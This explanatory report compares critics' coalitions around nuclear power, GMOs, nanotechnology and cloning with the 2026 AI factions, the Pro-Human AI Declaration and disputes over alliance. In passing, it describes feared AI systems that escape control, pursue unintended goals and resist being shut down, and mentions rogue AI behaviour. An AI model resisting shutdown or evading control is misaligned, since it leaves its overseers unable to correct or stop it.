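# How alliances among critics of technology form and split, from nuclear power to AI

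## Who the critics are, and what counts as an alliance or a split

Since the 1950s, organized critics have tried to stop, slow or regulate nuclear power stations, genetically modified organisms (GMOs, chiefly crops whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory), nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), and proposals to clone people or lengthen human life. The critics of a technology often had little else in common. Winegrowers occupied a building site with students, and religious conservatives were on the same side as some feminists. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a similar mix of critics, including researchers who think it could kill everyone, scholars who study biased software, trade unions, and people who live near data centers (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs). Whether they will work together, and for how long, is an open question in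 American politics, and the earlier controversies are the obvious place to look for evidence.

### Joining, redirecting and splitting

A coalition, or alliance, is a set of organizations that stay separate but pool money, staff, marchers or other resources behind a shared demand. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, applies the word both to groups that meet for a single march and to formal, named alliances that last for years. A merger doesn't count, because the organizations stop being separate. Newspapers often call it a coalition when two senators vote the same way, each for private reasons, but it isn't one under this definition because they have pooled nothing.

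A group joins a coalition when it commits effort to the common demand, whatever its reasons. Van Dyke and Amos cite Jeffrey Haydu's study of the American campaign against adulterated food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers in that campaign feared the big businesses of the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued that impure food led to diseased appetites and so to drink, while the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role as protectors of the household. The groups didn't have to settle which account was right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement on a measure for different reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement."

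Critics redirect attention when they move their effort from one danger to another, either within a technology or by leaving it for the next one. Sometimes they do it to win allies. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, played down their main goal, autonomy, and stressed pollution and economic exploitation instead, which brought them the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International.

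An alliance splits when its members stop working together or start to campaign against one another. The American group Feminists for Life once worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and against domestic violence. Neither side changed its mind about abortion, but after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade* made it a central issue for feminists, Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, had growing trouble finding partners.

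An alliance can also end without a split. Van Dyke and Amos describe an American antiwar coalition that dissolved once the Democrats had won the White House, because many of its Democratic members had seen Republican leadership as the problem and left. Groups that never cooperated cannot split, even if they are rude to each other, and much of the bad feeling among AI's critics is between groups like these.

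### Four earlier controversies

**Nuclear power.** In one of the first challenges, the United Auto Workers and two other unions contested the permit for a reactor near Detroit in 1956. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. A mass movement followed in the 1970s. Winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, in 1975, and the utility never built it. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where the Clamshell Alliance, a regional coalition, had occupied a construction site. Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) strengthened the opposition. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because of cost as well as protest, but one of the two reactors planned for Seabrook opened in 1990. Germany closed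 its last reactors in 2023, while France kept most of its fleet. In 2024 Microsoft, which needs electricity for AI, agreed to buy the output of a reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island.

**Genetically modified organisms.** The scientists doing the work were the first to raise the alarm. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for moving genes between organisms. The next year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium, or temporary halt, on the riskier experiments at its universities. The bigger fight was over food. When modified American soybeans reached European ports in 1996, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and small farmers campaigned against them, and supermarkets began to drop modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has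 let member states ban their cultivation. American farmers now plant modified seed on more than nine-tenths of their corn and soybean acreage. Opponents in the United States won a labeling law in Vermont, but in 2016 Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule. When a federal law displaces state or local law on the same subject, lawyers call it preemption.

**Nanotechnology.** In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a hypothetical accident, later known in headlines as "gray goo," in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in a widely read essay in 2000. The most persistent campaigners had other concerns. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organization that had earlier fought modified seeds, called for a moratorium, arguing that nobody had properly tested the new particles for toxicity.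 It also objected to corporate control of the technology. In 2007 some forty environmental, consumer and labor groups published joint principles for oversight. No government adopted a general moratorium, though the European Union required labels on nanomaterials in cosmetics. In most places the campaign faded without a victory or a dramatic defeat.

**Cloning and life extension.** In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and legislators in many countries moved to ban human cloning. American religious conservatives wanted to outlaw the cloning of human embryos even for research. Some feminists and environmentalists on the left also supported a ban or a moratorium, because they feared a trade in women's eggs and the design of children to order. The House of Representatives passed a full ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. The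 United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and many countries outlaw cloning to produce a child.

Opposition to life extension was much smaller and came mostly from ethicists and commissions, above all the President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, whose 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* questioned the pursuit of "ageless bodies". There were no mass marches or site occupations, and research on ageing continued. This is therefore the weakest of the earlier cases. The cloning debate offers some evidence about how left and right cooperate, but the critics of life extension scarcely formed an alliance, so there was little that could split.

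### The AI factions in late 2026

Writers who map the AI debate divide it into different numbers of factions. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier counted three, and separated people who worried about far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, covers only American politics and counts six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage updated the guide just after the November midterm elections.

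The critics oppose the Tech Right, a group that includes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Its members believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. They want a single federal law to preempt state laws.

The AI safety camp consists of groups mainly concerned that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The worst of these dangers, which they call existential risks, are human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the camp to a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists, where a young Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. He later concluded that nobody knew how to make it safe, and he now wants its development shut down. The camp also has roots in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good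 on the basis of evidence, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving. (Justen discloses that this foundation also funds his employer.) People from the two backgrounds disagree most about Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Those close to Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical for building what it warns against, while those close to Coefficient Giving are more likely to see it as a cautious competitor that might prevent a catastrophe. Since 2023 the camp has also taken up job loss, child safety and the concentration of power, which makes it both larger and harder to define.

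The AI ethics camp is mainly concerned with harms already occurring, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. It grew out of mid-2010s research on fairness, including findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in software that informs prison sentences. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020. Justen thinks the camp has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that also objects to its use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Some of its institutions no longer focus on judging single products. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, for example, argues that the question is whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

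That is very close to the position of the AI Populists, the newest faction on Gage's map. According to the guide's September edition, Gage's *The AI Factions*, they start from the question of who has power, while every other faction starts from what AI is. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors back them. Their main tactic is to push for a moratorium on new data centers, although some of them think this is the wrong fight. The wider left also disagrees about what it wants from AI. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a debate among organizers in Atlanta in which some argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others held that the technology is imperial beyond repair.

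MAGA Populists are the part of President Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies. Justen names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Marjorie Taylor Greene as examples, and lists job loss, child safety, and threats to family and religion among their worries. They are at odds with the Tech Right inside the same party. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) treats this rift as a division among conservatives over how to approach the technology at all. It is unclear how well organized the populists are. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) covers Humans First, a group that opposes data centers and claims to represent the base. The group has roots in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of around 2010. Conservative outlets have disowned it as a front for the left, and people familiar with the administration told Axios that it had no influence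 there.

The Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

This report does not treat labor, meaning trade unions and their federations, as a separate faction because members' interests differ by occupation. The building trades unions, whose members build power plants and data centers, want the work and resist talk of a moratorium. Two unions of teachers and professors help pay for a populist campaign group. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over consent and payment for the use of their work in training AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought them to a common position.

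It is also unclear who counts as a critic. *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, puts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk on the same side as Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, because all of them favor slowing or regulating AI. The grouping is fair as a list of people who have called for restraint, but odd as a list of allies, since the first three run the companies that the others want to restrain.

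These factions sometimes take the same side. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Sanders, Warren, Bannon, Greene and two Republican senators had all opposed it. Commentators call this a horseshoe coalition, because the two ends of politics bend toward each other. The Tech Right's moratorium would have halted regulation, while the one populists want would halt construction. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, worked with the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, and the state became the first to impose a data center moratorium. Hochul ordered a one-year pause, but Gonzalez had wanted three years, and by August she was touring the state to press Hochul to sign a further bill.

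### Words that divide and words for division

Part of the difficulty is that groups use the same words to mean different things, so two of them can sign a letter demanding safe and accountable AI and want almost nothing in common. In Gage's September edition, "safety" means protection from extinction to the AI safety camp, from bias and discrimination to the ethics camp, and from harm to children to MAGA Populists. The Tech Right sees it as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. The meaning of "accountability" varies nearly as much. To safety groups it means tests of AI models, and to populists it means antitrust cases and subpoenas.

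Sociologists use the word "frame" for a group's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. "AI companies have grown too powerful, and antitrust law should break them up" is one frame. "Nobody can control the next generation of models, so governments should halt it" is another, even if both end in a demand for regulation. A frame dispute is an argument inside a movement over which account should lead. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, give the example of the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons (not power stations), whose members agreed that something was wrong but fought bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. Such disputes both hurt and helped the groups involved, and they need not end in a break. American opponents of the death penalty divided into people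 who wanted to abolish it and lawyers who worked to save one client at a time, but each side still considered the other indispensable.

Movement spillover occurs when people, groups, ideas or tactics pass from one movement to a later one. In *Social Movement Spillover*, Meyer and Whittier (1994) studied the American peace movement of the 1980s, which borrowed from the women's movement ways of organizing that were meant to avoid hierarchy. They suggest four routes for spillover: coalitions, overlapping communities, shared personnel, and changes that one movement makes in the wider environment.

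Co-optation means winning over part of an opposition with access, money or a partial concession, as when a company gives a moderate group a seat on an advisory board and the group then drops out of a boycott. Scholars disagree about the word. *The inner struggle* (Guevara Fino, 2025) reports the complaint that it judges activists morally in terms remote from their own experience. The complaint has some force, because allies can disagree about whether an outcome is co-optation or a victory. A radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderates. For example, people who chain themselves to a gate may make the petitioners outside look reasonable or discredit them.

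The evidence here is mostly American and western European. Protesters also fought reactors in India and genetically modified crops in the Philippines, but historians and sociologists writing in English have studied the reactor protests at Wyhl and Seabrook far more closely. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, a gap that matters now that so much depends on what MAGA Populists do. Ring-Ramirez and Earl point out in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* that nearly all the methods for studying spillover start from movements the researcher already expects to be connected. Anyone who compares nuclear power with AI because the two look alike runs the same risk of finding the resemblance they expected.

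## The case for one broad alliance

Many critics of AI think their factions should campaign together, and some have done so since 2025. They argue that people with different fears often want the same measures and oppose the same few companies, and that no group can beat those companies alone.

Critics with different concerns support testing AI models before release, for example. AI safety groups want tests because a model might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developers' control. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, has signed a call for tests of whether chatbots make suicidal thoughts worse. In May 2026 Steve Bannon and more than sixty other Trump loyalists asked the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). One government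 office could run all of these tests.

Some effective altruists made a bolder argument in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. They held that the safety and ethics camps were fighting a shared battle, because every harm that either camp feared came from a handful of companies making decisions for everyone else without oversight. They wanted the argument to work however capable AI turned out to be. Suppose that language models are only "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors used for programs that string words together without understanding them. A company can still do great damage by putting a stupid system in charge of medical care or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons, and its promises of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) distract people from that damage. If superintelligence really is close, the same company is risking everyone's life without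 their permission. Either way, they argued, the remedy is to slow or stop the research, counter the hype and bring in public scrutiny. Antitrust cases, copyright suits and limits on computing power would all help.

On this view, the two camps also had complementary strengths. The ethics camp had been right earlier about corporate power and was better at exposing hype, while the safety camp brought urgency and a habit of asking how a dangerous system could be stopped before anyone had built one. But it is easier for the camps to agree on an opponent than on a remedy, since people who think OpenAI has too much power can still disagree about whether to break it up, regulate it or shut its research down.

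The claim about weakness is easier to support. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, thinks her union could perhaps have pressed lawmakers on child safety by itself, but with limited force. She thinks lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some political opponents joined in. The critics' opponents also have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The Future of Life Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that has done most to bring the factions together, budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising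 campaign in early 2026, and as a charity it cannot endorse candidates.

### Agreeing on the measure without agreeing on the reason

Cass Sunstein developed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement in the 1990s, largely to explain how courts function despite disagreements over principle. Two judges may disagree about whether prison exists to deter crime or to give criminals what they deserve, but they can still agree to sentence a particular burglar to four years.

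In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that scholars of AI policy do the same. They saw a field divided between people working on near-term problems, such as biased software, and people working on long-term ones, such as machines that surpass human abilities. Under their proposal, the two sides first ask whether they can settle their disagreement soon with the evidence they have, and then whether some practical problem needs an answer before then. If they can't settle the disagreement and the problem is urgent, they look for a specific policy that each side can support for its own reasons, and they can keep debating those reasons in the journals.

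Scholars concerned with AI's near-term harms and those concerned with its long-term risks can support the same policy for different reasons. Some worry that criminals or propagandists will exploit a new language model, and others worry that anyone will one day be able to download a very advanced system. Both have grounds to want researchers to consider misuse before they publish. Both might also support rules against the covert manipulation of citizens. A near-term scholar might want such rules as a check on companies that profit from surveillance, while a long-term scholar might fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to fix its own values in place indefinitely. Stix and Maas also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an agreement between people who had different reasons for supporting it.

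They also offer some history, which is the weakest part of the paper. They say the nanotechnology community damaged itself in 2003, when Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley quarreled in public and the press reduced the field to a caricature of two camps. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s did better. They kept to agreed policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. But those scientists shared a training and a vocabulary, unlike a teachers' union and an evangelical church. Drexler and Smalley were mainly arguing about whether certain machines were chemically possible, and an agreement on policy would not have settled that.

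### From one demand to 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a much broader alliance, first around a single demand and then around a long list. On October 22, 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon among the signers, along with Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

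These people were hardly a coalition, since most of them did nothing more than sign their names. In 2023, an earlier letter from the institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures. Elon Musk signed it and then started his own AI company.

The institute's next attempt, which took more work, was a meeting of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. According to Nguyen, none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Union representatives sat next to church leaders. The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry because Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, had seen corporate interests take over earlier conferences. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised at how fast people agreed. At least 94 percent of those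 attending approved each principle.

The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), came out on March 4. Its 33 principles (the newspaper Dawn reported 34) fall into five groups: human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of children and close relationships, personal freedom and privacy, and AI companies' liability for the harm they do.

Some of the principles are specific enough to become law. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. Other principles, such as "Genuine Value Creation", are very vague.

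The organizations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, also signed. The individual signers include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the Signal Foundation.

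It is harder to say who declined, because the New Orleans guest list is private. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, and The Verge had to correct its article on this. The list of organizations published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) does not include the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (which Gebru founded), or any construction union. They may have refused or never been asked. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need "elaboration" before becoming policy.

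The poll covered 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Eighty percent preferred a summary of the declaration's approach, and 10 percent preferred fast development with few rules. Support was 89 percent among Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent among Trump voters. An advocacy group wrote the questions, which probably raised support, but wording alone can't explain a margin of eight to one. The poll can't show which principles voters would give up to get the others.

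### One principle, three readings

One of the 33 principles, headed "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the October 2025 demand that superintelligence development be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until there is strong public buy-in. Safety researchers, union officials and religious conservatives have all signed this demand. Below is a reconstruction of how each might understand it.

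The safety researcher fears losing control of a system more capable than its makers, which might pursue a goal they never intended and resist being shut down. The first condition, about scientific consensus, is therefore the one that matters to this reader.

The union official has read that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told reporters superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. Scientific consensus about control offers the official little comfort, because even a perfectly controlled machine would put the union's members out of work. The official relies instead on the second condition, because a public facing mass unemployment might refuse its consent.

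Religious conservatives may object to the AI project itself. Fortune reports that many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god". *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Someone who thinks building a superhuman mind is idolatrous will not change their view because engineers have made it safe or because most voters want one, so for them a conditional ban is only the strictest ban on offer.

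These differences do not divide the signers at present, because scientists have reached no such consensus. But suppose that in 2030 most AI researchers announced that they had solved the problem of control. The safety researcher might be ready to lift the ban. The union official would want a settlement on jobs first, and the religious conservative would want to make the ban permanent. Stix and Maas warn that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle in this way. The parties never discussed the limits of their agreement, so they may not discover them until a situation like this arises.

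### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the same ban partly because he does not want the future left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", as he put it in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 15, 2026, he and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event in Washington that the Future of Life Institute organized to press Congress to act faster. The program also featured Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had since left Anthropic over safety fears, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) the day before. Other announced speakers included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

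The timing was good because leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development. President Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

The two headliners also disagreed about China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, as Curi (2026) recounts in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Neither man proposed doing both, though a government could in principle. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it.

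### The trouble with agreed wording

The main objection to a broad alliance is that shared wording hides disagreements about priorities and trade-offs, which are what most political fights are about. The declaration is open to this criticism because its signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. For example, they oppose both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence. A government that broke up the leading companies to prevent monopolies might turn a race among a few competitors into a race among many. Someone would then have to decide which danger was worse, and the declaration does not rank them.

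Agreeing on priorities is just as hard, because Congress passes few laws on technology and a group whose issue comes second may wait years for its turn. Garcia told Curi that she would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. When asked what kind of solution she had in mind, Weingarten mentioned an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on students' data. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, has praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market statistics. These are all reasonable goals, but achieving them would do little to stop superintelligence.

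Stix and Maas anticipated much of this. They accept that an early agreement on one policy can end the discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. They worry most about vague agreements. If the parties settle on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they stop discussing their differences without having produced a usable policy. Stix and Maas propose tying each agreement to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with named tests, so that a group can check what it is signing and leave when the measure no longer suits it.

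Organizers give a similar reply. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says his group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers, a researcher who studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners disagree about many things but stay united because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on one such goal. In New Orleans, Javorsky repeatedly heard that nobody would have "the luxury" of debating other issues if they got this one wrong.

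The reply is sound, but it supports a narrower alliance than the one the declaration promotes. By Stix and Maas's standard, the single demand of October 2025 is a better basis for cooperation than the 33 principles. The principles are more useful as a list from which different groups of signers can choose bills to pursue. Sanders told the September assembly that the following week he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Supporters of such a bill have to agree on what counts as superintelligence, who enforces the ban and what would end it.

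## The case for keeping apart

Some critics of AI could agree on the wording of a joint statement and still refuse to sign it together. Many AI ethics researchers think the safety camp repeats AI companies' claims about how powerful the technology is, and that an alliance would make those claims more believable. Some people in the safety camp fear instead that a popular movement will take on other causes until hardly anyone in it remembers the danger it began with.

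### The reply to the pause letter

The ethics camp's best-known statement on the subject is a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 28, 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

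Gebru and colleagues named harms they thought the letter had overlooked: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic text and images reproducing prejudice and making it harder to know what to believe, and a few people gaining a great deal of power. They blamed the omissions on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They described the institute as a longtermist organization that broadly favored a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonize space.

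Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's vocabulary. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to treat the software as the thing that acts, and to lose sight of the company that built it and chose to release it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products put out. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and the workers who filter traumatic material out of AI systems. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics, because they thought most academics benefiting from the AI boom depended on Silicon Valley's money.

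They did not want a pause even as a first step. They saw the race to build larger models as a series of business decisions, and campaigning about its speed seemed to them to mean accepting that it would continue. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation.

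### Distraction, flattery and inherited values

The reply combines several objections, and they have different consequences for an alliance.

One argument for keeping apart is that talk of extinction draws attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is already hurting. This is a factual claim, and researchers have since tested part of it in experiments. Campaigners now use the argument too. In October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI after industry leaders had warned that their technology could kill everyone. The DSA Tech Action Working Group, a group of local socialists, published a guide for people who wanted to testify, *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026). The group wrote that New Yorkers had no need to imagine future harms because they were "living them right now", and suggested facial recognition, electricity bills and prices set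 by surveillance as topics.

Another objection is that such talk flatters the companies. A firm that says its product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and can then present itself as the only party competent to advise on the rules. Gebru still holds this view. In Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), an interview published on October 1, she argued that the companies should face liability under existing law and were instead making "a ploy for regulatory capture".

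This objection is now harder to defend in one respect, because AI has improved enormously since 2023 and critics can no longer dismiss powerful systems as imaginary. The point about accountability still holds, since a company is at least as responsible for a capable system as for a weak one. The evidence on capture is mixed. The New York socialists complained that the council was giving chief executives a "spotlight", but in NYC-DSA's *Rally* (2026), a notice for a protest at the same hearing, they said that only Meta had sent a representative without the threat of a subpoena. If the companies had been eager to write their own rules, they would presumably have come more willingly.

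The last objection concerns values. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, to a set of overlapping ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the thinking behind the ambition has its roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability while building systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power.

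An idea's origins don't determine whether it is right, and a person can fear losing control of AI without wanting to colonize space. Gebru and Torres also criticize the effort to build AGI, which much of the safety camp now wants to prohibit. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures, and should not build all-purpose systems. In practice, this is fairly close to the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute has demanded since October 2025, but Gebru and Torres distrust the larger aims of the people demanding it.

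A campaign could answer the first objection by giving present harms equal time, and the second by attacking the companies and refusing their money. It could do little about the third, because someone who believes that effective altruists have inherited the outlook of eugenicists will not join them just because the campaign changes its message.

Not everyone in the ethics camp holds the strongest view. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decisions, accepts that long-term risks are serious and objects only to making AGI the sole focus. The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio compared going to a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service of somebody else's religion, but *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that skeptics should have a place in the discussion.

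### A different set of allies

The AI Now Institute has built alliances while keeping away from the safety camp. In July 2025 it helped lead a coalition behind a "People's AI Action Plan", a response to the Trump administration's plan for the industry. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, predicted that whenever the groups asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?", according to the institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist*.

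More Perfect Union, a media organization sympathetic to labor, co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York on October 19, 2026, five weeks after Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The speakers included the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao and the former antitrust chief Lina Khan, according to the AI Now Institute. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, used the event to back a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centers.

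In the weeks around the assembly, the institute's staff repeatedly raised the question of evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety problems from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and pointed to engineers' established methods for assessing risk. Her colleague Boyan Milanov attributed the rogue behavior of AI systems partly to companies' failure to follow ordinary cybersecurity practice. Kate Brennan, its senior director, tried to move a discussion of regulation from "abstract risk" to harms that companies were already causing.

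None of them said they would refuse to work with anyone. Khlaaf and a safety researcher could both testify in favor of mandatory testing. They would probably disagree about which tests to require, because she wants companies to meet existing engineering standards, while many safety researchers think the most important tests do not exist yet.

An alliance without the safety camp also has frame disputes. Two days after the assembly, *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) described a chapter whose members agreed that the AI industry was bad but disagreed about why.

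### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who shares many of the safety camp's concerns, advised the camp not to build a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025), he argues that few people will march because of a technical argument about losing control of machines, so organizers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies in general. These concerns are easier to explain and have more obvious remedies, so he expects them to take over the movement when its leaders struggle to say what followers should do next.

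Leicht thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable because its demands keep changing. A movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would later have been campaigning for something unworkable. Experts can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but a crowd that has marched for it may feel betrayed. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy and could not carry them over to another.

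AI safety campaigners also lack a public measure of success, because nobody can see the probability of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and back because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. AI safety campaigners may even celebrate a change that might increase the danger, such as a company's decision to stop releasing its strongest models and use them only internally.

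Leicht expects a failed movement to damage the safety camp's existing assets, including unorganized public support. He believes the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws depended on senators believing the opposition was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year cultivating populist groups, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the phone calls against it as astroturfing, or fake grassroots support.

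The other asset is the credibility of experts. Officials who know little about AI safety will judge it by its most visible protesters. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only when the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult if the same foundations pay for both. He prefers narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He praises Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists.

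Leicht likes narrow groups partly because outsiders would not identify them as primarily concerned with AI safety. But if safety funders paid for these groups, opponents could accuse them of astroturfing more fairly than they could accuse a group that declared its purpose.

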